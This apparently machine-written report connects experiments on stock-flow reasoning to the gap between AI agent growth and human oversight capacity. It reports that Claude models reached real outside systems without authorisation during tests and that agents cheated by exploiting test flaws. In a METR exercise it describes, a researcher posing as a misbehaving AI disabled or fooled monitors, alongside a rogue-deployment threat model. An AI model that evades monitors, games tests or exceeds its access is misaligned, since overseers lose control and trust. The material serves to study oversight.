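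Another experiment used a very simple problem. A store starts empty, and each minute ten people enter and five leave. 37 students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes, and 18 got it wrong. Most of those 18 wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, the number of people the store gains each minute, instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

### The correlation heuristic

Choosing the minute when the store fills fastest and writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 are related mistakes, because in both cases people give the stock the pattern of its net inflow. Cronin and colleagues use the term "correlation heuristic" for the mistaken rule that a stock follows the pattern of its inflow or net inflow.

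To test whether people apply the rule to the whole course of a stock, the researchers showed each of 282 MIT students one of eight simple pairs of flows and asked them to sketch the number of people in the store over time. Overall, 54% drew the right shape. The share was 83% when the flows were constant and 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

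In one of the eight graphs, the number of people entering the store rises steadily but stays below the number leaving until the last minute, so the number inside keeps falling. A firm that increases its hiring too little would show a similar pattern. About 42% of the students who saw this graph drew the wrong shape for the number inside, and 44% of those copied the rising inflow. Nearly a fifth of the students who saw the graph therefore drew the number inside rising while more people left than entered.

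The heuristic is tempting because it often works. The yearly US budget deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.8 between 1950 and 2005, even though the debt keeps rising when the deficit falls, and shrinks only if the government runs a surplus. School may reinforce the habit, because children practise many problems in which doubling one quantity doubles another. Cronin and colleagues suggest that this could encourage people to expect proportional relations everywhere, though they did not test the idea.

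### Is the question at fault?

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, think that the department store task misleads people who understand accumulation. People can answer the first two questions by reading off a peak, so they are encouraged to look for another one. The jagged lines draw the eye to the minute with the largest gap between them. The "can't be determined" box leads people to suspect that the question may be a trick. People are also never asked directly when the number of people in the store was rising.

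Their revised version began with that direct question, left out the box and the questions about flows, and used smoother lines. They randomly assigned 69 engineering students in Helsinki to this version or the original. With the revised version, 88% found the fullest minute, compared with 41% for the original, and 72% found the emptiest, compared with 24%. On the direct question, 81% answered correctly.

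The same researchers' other revisions worked less consistently. In an experiment with 219 students, splitting the direct question into two and keeping the jagged lines produced no gain. In another experiment, with about 50 people in each group, 44% of those given the baseline version correctly identified the fullest minute. Dropping the hard question about the emptiest minute raised this to 69%, and asking people to explain in writing how to use the graph raised it to 70%. But with both changes the figure was only 55%, which is not a statistically clear improvement over the baseline. If each change removed an obstacle, the two together should have helped at least as much as either one alone. The wording evidently matters a great deal, but it is hard to tell which parts of it make the difference.

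*Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (Fischer, 2015) adds evidence that the graph format hides what people know. In one experiment, 107 people described in words how the flows would have to change to produce a given result, then drew their answer on a graph. They were right 89% of the time in words and 57% of the time on the graph. Asked to show an inflow equal to the outflow, 22% drew two parallel lines some distance apart. The older experiments would have counted this as stock-flow failure, although these people may have known the answer.

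The same participants also answered purely verbal multiple-choice problems, and 86% chose correctly. The bathtub question had three options, so a third of those guessing would be expected to get it right. If all the questions had three options, about 79% of participants would have known the answer, which is still far above the results with graphs.

Practice with similar problems can also help. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) had 63 people compare a bank account problem with a water tank problem before they did the department store task. For some of them, the stock in both practice problems rose and then fell, as it does in the store. The table lists their result beside the critics' results.

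| Change to the task | Without the change | With the change | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question first, smoother lines, no box (Hämäläinen and colleagues) | 41% | 88% | 69 |
| Direct question in two parts, jagged lines, no box (Hämäläinen and colleagues) | 57% | 58% | 219 |
| Answer in words instead of a drawing (Fischer) | 57% | 89% | 107 |
| Number of people at the start given, data in sentences (Fischer) | 40% | 80% | 170, across several versions |
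| Practice on problems with the same pattern (Gonzalez and Wong) | 42% | 66% | 63 |

Each group had only about 30 people, so chance could account for some of the benefit of practice. The practice also came with step-by-step instructions, yet only 62% of the participants drew the stock correctly in at least one of the two problems.

These differences may arise because people who look at a graph as a whole do better than people who concentrate on details such as peaks. *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, by Fischer and Gonzalez, proposes this as the mechanism behind stock-flow failure. In a related study of 148 people, which Fischer summarises, those who tended to see the overall shape of a figure made fewer mistakes about the stock, as did those who had just practised looking at whole pictures.

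But seeing the overall shape is evidently not enough. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) asked 957 people online which of the two areas between the lines was larger, the one before the crossing or the one after it. They answered correctly about 98% of the time. Immediately afterwards, only 18% could identify the minute when the most people were in the store, and 13% the minute when the fewest were. Participants could see which area was larger but did not realise what that meant for the number of people in the store. The results were similar across 18 versions of the graph, even though the areas differed much more obviously in some than in others.

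That study also suggests that the correlation heuristic explains only some of the errors. About half of the wrong answers about the fullest minute fitted the heuristic, and a third were "can't be determined". People who chose that answer had not confused a stock with its flow and may have given up.

Both sets of results can be right. Hämäläinen and colleagues show that most engineering students can tell when a stock is rising if asked, while Cronin and colleagues show that many well-educated people do not think to ask themselves. The critics' direct question is a very good hint, because the stock peaks when the rise ends, and a board reading a report on hiring may have nobody to give it that hint. Booth Sweeney and Sterman accept that people often reason better in familiar surroundings than in a laboratory, but they point out that managers commonly see stocks and flows as graphs and spreadsheets,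 including ones of "hiring and attrition".

### Stocks that respond late

Hiring overseers is harder than filling a store because overseers take time to train. Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested people on a simple problem with a delay, in which a factory wants to keep 50,000 products in stock. Orders rise without warning from 10,000 to 11,000 a week, and production takes four weeks to respond. In those weeks the factory ships 1,000 more products a week than it makes, so its stock drops to 46,000. To rebuild the stock, production has to rise above 11,000 for a time, for example to 12,000 for four weeks, before it settles at 11,000.

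The average score was 41%. Only 44% of the students showed production rising above orders. Most of the others let it rise to the new level of orders and stop there, which would leave the factory permanently 4,000 products short. Of the students asked to draw the stock as well, 23% showed production exceeding orders, compared with 63% of those who drew production alone, even though drawing the stock was supposed to help them notice the shortfall. Students who drew both may have run out of time, since they had more to draw in the same ten minutes.

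A firm that checks its agents' work can make the same mistake. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a week and reviewers check 800. After ten weeks, 2,000 changes are waiting. If the firm then raises its capacity to 1,000 reviews a week, the backlog stops growing but stays at 2,000. Clearing it takes more than 1,000 reviews a week, for example 1,100 a week for 20 weeks.

Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) analyses the best-known experiment on delays, the beer distribution game. Four players manage the stocks of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place an order with the next company up the chain. Both orders and shipments take time to arrive. A player is charged 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case owed to a customer. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and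 eight every week after that.

This one small change made orders at the brewery rise to an average peak of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying, and later collapse. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, the average team's costs were about ten times those of a sensible ordering rule. Judging by their orders, the players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Hämäläinen and colleagues note that players tend to blame erratic customers for swings that come from the delays.

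A manager who forgets about recruits in training would produce similar swings. Suppose a firm has 1,000 overseers, 10% of them leave each year, and training takes two years. The number it needs then rises permanently to 1,200. Each year the manager hires enough people to replace those who leave and fill the whole shortage, without counting anyone still in training. The firm hires 300 people in year 0 and, because none of them has qualified yet, another 300 in year 1. By year 3 it has 1,380 overseers and stops hiring for two years. By year 7 it has about 1,090. A manager who counted the trainees would hire 300 people once and 120 a year after that, and would have 1,200 overseers from year 2 onwards.

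Forgetting the trainees does less harm if the load doubles every year, because the firm will soon need the extra people. The harm comes when growth slows. Paich and Sterman studied this situation in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), using a simulated company that launches a new product. Players set the price and decide how much production capacity to build. Word of mouth makes sales grow quickly, capacity takes time to adjust, and demand drops once most potential customers have bought the product. Players did much worse than they could have, especially when the feedback loops in the market were strong. They improved on average when they played again, but strong feedback still hurt their results as much as before.

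Playing such games may not teach people much about stocks either. Many of the students in *Bathtub Dynamics* had played the beer game, and they averaged 46% on the factory problem, compared with 33% for the others. They were more likely to draw production rising above orders, but mainly because they remembered that things go up and down in the game. One wrote, "Some sort of wild variation (this is the beer game, right?)". Those who had played were no better than the others at making the extra production match the shortfall, or at the bathtub problems.

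### Guessing where a doubling leads

Planning for overseers also requires forecasting their workload. People who extend an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low. In experiments from the 1970s, which Fischer reviews, Wagenaar and colleagues found underestimates of up to 90%. Later researchers found the same tendency whether people saw numbers, saw graphs or watched the growth happen.

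One explanation is that people extend the last few values they remember in a straight line. Suppose a firm had 2,000 agents last year and has 4,000 now. Someone who adds 2,000 for each further year expects 14,000 agents in five years. If the number doubles every year, there will be 128,000, so the forecast is 89% too low. Fischer argues from her own experiments that this explanation is too simple, and that people perceive some of the curve's shape but judge it badly.

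Even a short-range forecast can lead to understaffing when training takes two years. The straight-line forecast gives 8,000 agents in two years instead of 16,000, so a manager who relied on it would hire for half the load, even if they understood the training delay perfectly.

This error is easier to avoid than stock-flow failure. Someone who knows that the number of agents doubles every year can keep multiplying by two, whereas people in the experiments had to work out the growth from the data. But a firm doesn't know how long the doubling will last. A cautious planner may reasonably expect growth to slow, in which case a low forecast reflects that expectation rather than a failure to understand exponential growth.

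### Agents, overseers and the gap between them

For the number of agents, the correlation heuristic gives the right answer as long as growth stays exponential. If the net inflow at time t is exp(gt), adding it up over time gives

stock = exp(gt) / g

apart from a constant that soon becomes negligible. The stock then has the same shape as its net inflow. A firm whose agents increase from 1,000 to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 adds 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000. Both series double, so someone who confuses them comes to no harm. Cronin and colleagues call this an accident, since the heuristic fails as soon as growth departs from a pure exponential. A manager who has watched agents multiply for several years may have learned a rule that does not work for staff.

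Organizations tend to change how many overseers they hire in steps, when a budget goes up or an agency gets a new mandate. When the firm in the earlier worked example quadrupled its hiring, someone using the correlation heuristic would have expected its capacity to quadruple too. Capacity would eventually quadruple, but it would take until year 8 to reach half of that increase.

The heuristic is even more misleading about the oversight gap, which narrows only if capacity grows by more than the load. In that example, the gap nearly tripled in the year the first recruits from the surge qualified. Someone who saw only the fourfold increase in hiring might well have concluded that the firm was catching up.

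When growth in agents slows, people can make the opposite mistake and assume that the load is falling. If a firm with 8,000 agents adds 4,000 in one year, 3,000 in the next and 2,000 in the year after, its total more than doubles to 17,000 over a period that might be reported as a decline in new deployments. One of Fischer's verbal problems has the same structure. It says that carbon dioxide emissions are twice the amount nature absorbs, and asks what happens to the concentration in the atmosphere if emissions fall by 30%. The concentration keeps rising, because emissions are still 40% higher than absorption. Although the verbal format was the easiest, people did worst on this problem, which most resembles a policy question. Of those who received it, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% for the bathtub problem.

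There are good reasons not to apply the laboratory results directly to firms and regulators. A firm can count its current overseers instead of inferring the number from past hiring. It can also use a spreadsheet to calculate how hiring, departures and the training delay will change that number, instead of relying on a heuristic. Stock-flow failure is most likely to matter where people judge informally, for example when a board approves a budget or a legislator hears that an agency has doubled its recruitment.

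Expert institutions can miss such errors too. Booth Sweeney and Sterman describe US government surveys in which the number of people who had ever used cocaine fell sharply from around the late 1980s. People leave that group only by dying, so the true number could not have fallen so fast even if nobody had tried the drug again. They say that the administration of the first President Bush used the figures as evidence that its war on drugs was working, and that no one in the drug policy establishment pointed out the problem until Homer, a system dynamics modeller, did so in 1993. This is a single case, and officials may have had political reasons not to look closely at good news.

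### A test with overseers in the story

The claim that people mistake a rise in hiring for a closing oversight gap is an inference from the experiments described here, which were about stores, bathtubs, factories and the atmosphere. A fairly cheap experiment could test it directly.

Participants would see a graph of a review queue over 16 weeks and be asked when the backlog is largest. Agents submit 1,000 changes every week. Reviewers complete 900 in the first week, but their output drops to 600 by week 4 because they are training new colleagues, and then rises by 50 a week. Reviews catch up with submissions in week 12, so the backlog grows until the end of week 11, by a total of 2,400 changes. Participants who use the correlation heuristic would choose week 4, when submissions exceed reviews by the most. More than half of the backlog builds up after week 4, while the number of completed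 reviews is rising every week.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read this story, and the other half would see the same numbers presented as people entering and leaving a store. Within each half, some would first answer a direct question about when the backlog was growing, as Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend. The participants should include people who plan the staffing of AI oversight, since students may do better or worse than they do. The researchers would need about 170 people in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 50% to 65%.

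A second part would test decisions by having participants run a simulated firm for ten years, choosing each year how many overseers to recruit and how many agents to add. Recruits would take two years to train, and participants would be paid according to how much of the agents' work gets checked. Participants should be able to limit the number of agents because a manager who misjudges hiring may do no harm if they slow deployment when coverage drops. Some participants would see only hiring and the current number of overseers. Others would also see the number of trainees and a forecast of the load for the year when those trainees qualify.

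If the extra figures brought most people close to the best achievable result, better reporting could prevent much of the problem. If people had the figures and still cut hiring as soon as the first recruits qualified, the problem would be how they reason about delays. If experienced planners did well in both parts, there would be little reason to attribute oversight gaps in real firms to stock-flow failure, and cost or competition would be more likely causes.

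## Measurements of agent growth and of the capacity to check it

Even a planner who reasons correctly about stocks needs to know how fast the oversight load and capacity are growing. The broadest figures on load cover the computing power that agents run on, which is only an indirect measure of the work that people have to check. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has published unusually detailed evidence on capacity, describing what it could examine at AI companies and how long it took.

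### How many agents the hardware could run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, equivalent to doubling about every five and a half months (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The estimate combines data on chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs AI models.

The computing power of the same chips, measured in 8-bit arithmetic operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains that arithmetic speed leaves out a chip's memory and its communication with other chips, both of which affect how fast a model runs. Newer chips have improved a lot in both, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

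Epoch AI also publishes a growth rate for the flow, the computing power added each quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this flow has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Total computing power has grown at nearly the same rate since 2024, as it should when growth is close to exponential.

In the staffing model from earlier, if a firm's load grew 4.6-fold a year and its staff stayed constant, coverage would drop from 100% to 22% within a year. To keep full coverage in the long run, with two years of training and 10% attrition, the firm would have to hire about 34 people a year for each overseer it needs now, compared with 3.2 if its load doubled every year. No firm could do this for long, but a typical firm's load has probably not grown at the same rate as the world's chips.

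### From computing power to oversight load

Four quantities connect the hardware to the work of overseers:

oversight load = K · u · n · h

The checking load is the product of four quantities: K, the capacity to run agents; u, the share of that capacity in use; n, the number of actions or results that need checking per unit of agent computing; and h, the time a proper check takes. If K grows 4.6-fold and u stays constant, but n halves because more of the agents' work needs no checking, the load grows 2.3-fold. If h also doubles because the tasks are longer, the load grows 4.6-fold.

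The evidence on u is mixed. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, little capacity is idle, and the supply of chips limits how fast the load can grow. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, look further ahead and are uncertain whether demand will keep up with the chips companies have ordered. Both can be right, since a shortage now may lead companies to build too much.

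Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this component limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate how many chips the memory allows and how many agents those chips could run, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent. With today's most capable models, the hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so this equals roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

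If one person could oversee ten agents, as in the staffing model, watching the capable agents around the clock would take 14 to 70 million full-time overseers, and watching the cheaper agents would take 800 million. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Choosing a different AI model can therefore multiply the number of agents more than tenfold on the same hardware, but the work that needs checking probably does not always rise by the same factor. These totals count a cheap agent that sorts photographs the same as one that rewrites a bank's payment software.

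The values of n and h depend on what the agents do and how much damage a mistake could cause, and they cannot be estimated from K or the number of agents. A firm can measure n and h from its own records, and they would be the most useful figures for understanding its oversight load.

### Agents at work

Figures on actual use come closer to measuring how much work people have to check. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The monthly doubling describes only the most recent period, because the fit lets the growth rate change at certain dates. If it lasted a year, use would multiply by about 4,000, which is hardly possible. Spending measured this way can also rise without adding work to check, for example when a researcher switches to a more expensive model.

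Still, a few months of such growth would matter to the people who check the agents' work. As described earlier, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. If agent hours had doubled every month along with spending, the ratio would have passed 12 by mid-October.

Agents' output is also reaching people outside AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI, and a larger share of AI-assisted papers doesn't necessarily mean more papers for referees to read. Even so, the change was so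 fast that a journal that reviewed its refereeing policy in the spring would have based it on a very different situation.

Neither the number of frequent AI users nor spending on computing measures oversight load. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but this counts people, and one person may use a chatbot for recipes while another runs fifty agents. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Much of that may pay for training new models, which creates work for evaluators, but not in proportion to the spending.

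So far, there has been no visible rise in cyber incidents among US adults as agent activity has grown. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked adults about such incidents in June and again in September, and found no detectable increase in the share affected since the launch of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Such a survey could easily miss attacks on companies and rare, serious incidents.

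### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic gave a rare numerical example of a checking workload after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such incidents. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident from January.

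The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed all of those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

At five minutes per transcript, reading the flagged ones would occupy about 430 people for a year, and reading all of them would occupy about 22,000. Anthropic searched 3,400 times as many transcripts for its September report as for its July announcement. This is good evidence that automated checking can grow at least as fast as the work of agents when the question is narrow enough.

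The share of incidents the search would have missed is harder to estimate. The search found the four known incidents again, which resembles the planted-error test that Gan and Gan propose. If the incidents were unrelated, a search that caught half of all incidents would find all four only one time in 16. But all four came from the same partner's tests, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, so it may share their blind spots.

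The case also shows how a small outside team can improve a company's own checks. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to prepare material for METR. But evaluators can also add to the oversight work they are supposed to reduce, since a testing partner's setup let the models reach real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

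### Tests that no longer reach the limit

Establishing what a model cannot do can show that some kinds of harm are out of its reach, but evaluators need tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks that were ready to use.

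METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Anthropic also supplied a little evidence that its progress was in line with earlier trends. These grounds are reasonable, but relying on them takes more judgement than relying on a test that the model clearly fails.

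By September, METR was relying even more on the developer's information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with a small number of its own tests. METR does not attribute this reliance to a shortage of hard tasks. But an evaluator that is running out of its own tests has to depend more on the developer, and the quality of the check then depends on what the developer chooses to measure and share.

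Running tests is cheap by the standards of AI companies. Fully benchmarking Claude Opus 4.8 costs over $4,000, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. The price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months, but the most capable models use more tokens per question, and an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. Even at ten times the price, an evaluator could afford to test every major model. Writing and verifying the questions is harder because it takes experts.

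Even tests that are hard enough need maintenance. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The uncorrected benchmark was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated what they could do. Understating is more dangerous than overstating if someone uses the scores to argue that a model is not yet capable of something.

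Cheating can inflate scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes some apparently successful runs on the longest tasks in which the agent had exploited a flaw in the test. Someone therefore has to examine successes as well as failures, and this takes longer for tasks that would take a person days.

Unaided human judgement can lose value in the same way. When Epoch AI tested US adults, they correctly identified about 71% of images made by early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, but only 54% of those made by models released in 2025 or later. If people who cannot tell guess right half the time, the adults actually recognised about 42% of the older images and 8% of the newer ones. An organisation that relied on staff to spot fake images would have lost about four fifths of its ability to do so, even if its staff were as numerous and perceptive as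 before.

### How much METR could see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot outside assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

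A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because AI models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. The result shows that a log of every action gives full coverage only if the monitor that reads it is hard to fool.

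METR then checked Anthropic's models and risk assessments several times within a few months, on very different terms.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Ten business days of access to the model; benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
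| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to unpublished data and staff | Could redact non-public information; withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November assessment went deepest but gave the public the least evidence to examine. This is a predictable problem with outside checking. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they cannot publish, so a lightweight review of a finished report is easier to publish in full.

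### What the reviews of Anthropic's risk report established

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. The part on misalignment bases this conclusion on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if some misalignment existed. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so an AI system was already among its checkers.

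In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of this part. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

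The reviewers had only the report, so they could judge how well its evidence supported the conclusion but could not find out whether Anthropic had left something out or had run its tests properly. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and some of these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with the public version would therefore probably have been too optimistic.

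If the reviewers are right that the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, their conclusion weakens as models improve, and someone has to keep measuring capability to know how long it holds. In June, METR's own tests had already failed to find the limit of Mythos 5's capabilities. Arguments based on good monitoring or training might hold for longer, but the reviewers did not find them strong enough to rely on.

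On 5 November, METR published two documents from its deeper investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The section covers the possibility that AI speeds up its own development so much that people lose track of it.

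*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the findings depended on access to the private version of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Both versions might be accurate, but a reader of the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

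METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of research. As Brinsa summarises it, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main calculation, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

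Eleven weeks of close access thus narrowed the question but did not settle it. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. It noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, a claim that is hard for outsiders to assess without seeing the details.

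In the same investigation, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figures of 12 and two conflict less than they seem to, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power. If the staff were even partly right, the amount of code and analysis that people should check may have grown much more than the models improved.

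### The time a review takes

The risk report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR published its reviews 14 and 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had put forward Mythos 5.1, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after the second review. The Frontier Risk Report was quicker, appearing nine weeks after the end of the period it examined.

If the world's capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year, it increases by about 60% in 16 weeks, which is not long for a careful investigation. If AI research at Anthropic has really doubled in speed, it also makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. A review that takes the same time every year therefore describes an increasingly outdated situation, even if the reviewers work as well as ever.

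The delay can shrink if evaluators follow a company's work as it happens. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. It also gave them company hardware and desks, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto does not rule out redaction, however, and the November assessment showed how much evidence redaction can remove while leaving the conclusions intact.

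### Six people and their authority

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators this kind of access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff from checking Anthropic.

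The later reviews partly address the criticism about independence, because METR reached conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. It called an important part of the company's argument inadequate and thought a warning threshold might have been crossed. The reviews do not address the criticism about authority, because METR can publish a finding but, unlike a bank supervisor, has no regulatory powers to make Anthropic act on it.

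Staffing figures are too sparse to show how the capacity to check agents has changed. METR's *Progress Report* mentions new researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and contractors who became full-time employees, but gives no headcount or budget. A headcount could also overstate growth in capacity, because a contractor who joins the staff adds one person to the total but was already doing much of the same work. A team of six for each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would require 24 people who understand the technology well enough to question the developers' own experts, and the same companies compete to hire such people.

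The six also do a different job from the overseers in the staffing model. They examine whether the company's monitoring, tests and arguments are sound, rather than approving agents' actions one by one. Their work therefore grows with the number of new models, new uses and companies, and need not double when the number of agents doubles. METR published separate assessments connected with Anthropic's models in May, June, September, October and November, which is a demanding pace for a small organisation but not growth of 4.6 times a year.

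### Growth rates side by side

| Measure | Change or level | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents and their use* | | |
| World capacity to run agents | × 4.6 | Year to mid-2026 |
| Raw computing power of the same chips | × 2.6 | Year to mid-2026 |
| Computing power added each quarter | × 2.5 a year | Since 2024 |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers, at list prices | × 2 about every month | Recent trend, reported October 2026 |
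| Mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use | From 4% to 25% | April to August 2026 |
| *Checking* | | |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's search for incidents | From 141,000 to 481 million | July to September 2026 |
| METR staff with near-employee access at Anthropic | 6 | From October 2026 |
| Time from the models described to METR's reviews | 14 and 16 weeks | July to November 2026 |
| AI-generated images that people identify | 71% for early Midjourney models, 54% for models since 2025 | Reported December 2026 |

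The first two rows are comparable because both describe the same chips over the same year. Either can also be compared with the third row, as long as readers remember that the third describes a flow. Together, the rows show that a forecast of agent numbers based on raw computing power alone would have been much too low.

The growth in capacity to run agents is not comparable with the count of six METR staff. The two figures have different units, and the staff count is for a single date, with no growth rate. The six also work at one company, while the chips are spread around the world. Anthropic searched 3,400 times as many transcripts because it widened one search for one kind of incident, so the increase does not show that its oversight capacity grew by the same factor.

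The delay of 14 to 16 weeks can fairly be compared with the interval between Anthropic's model releases without estimating the oversight load. The comparison shows that Anthropic had already released newer models by the time the public reviews of the earlier ones appeared.

To measure the oversight gap, a company would have to record, for the same months, how many of its agents' actions and results needed checking, how long a proper check took, and how many hours its trained reviewers had available. Suppose that 60,000 results needed checking in one quarter, at ten minutes each, and the reviewers had 8,000 hours. Checking everything would take 10,000 hours, so they could check at most 80% of the results. If the number of results doubled by the next quarter and the reviewers' hours rose by 10%, they could check at most 44%. A company that already logs its agents' work and its employees' time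 could produce these figures without a worldwide count of agents.

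## Studies of fatigue, lost skill and missing trainees

Reviewers who are tired or out of practice catch fewer errors per hour, so a count of people or hours can overstate oversight capacity. If a firm has 20% more reviewers than last year, but each one catches 20% fewer errors, together they catch 4% fewer.

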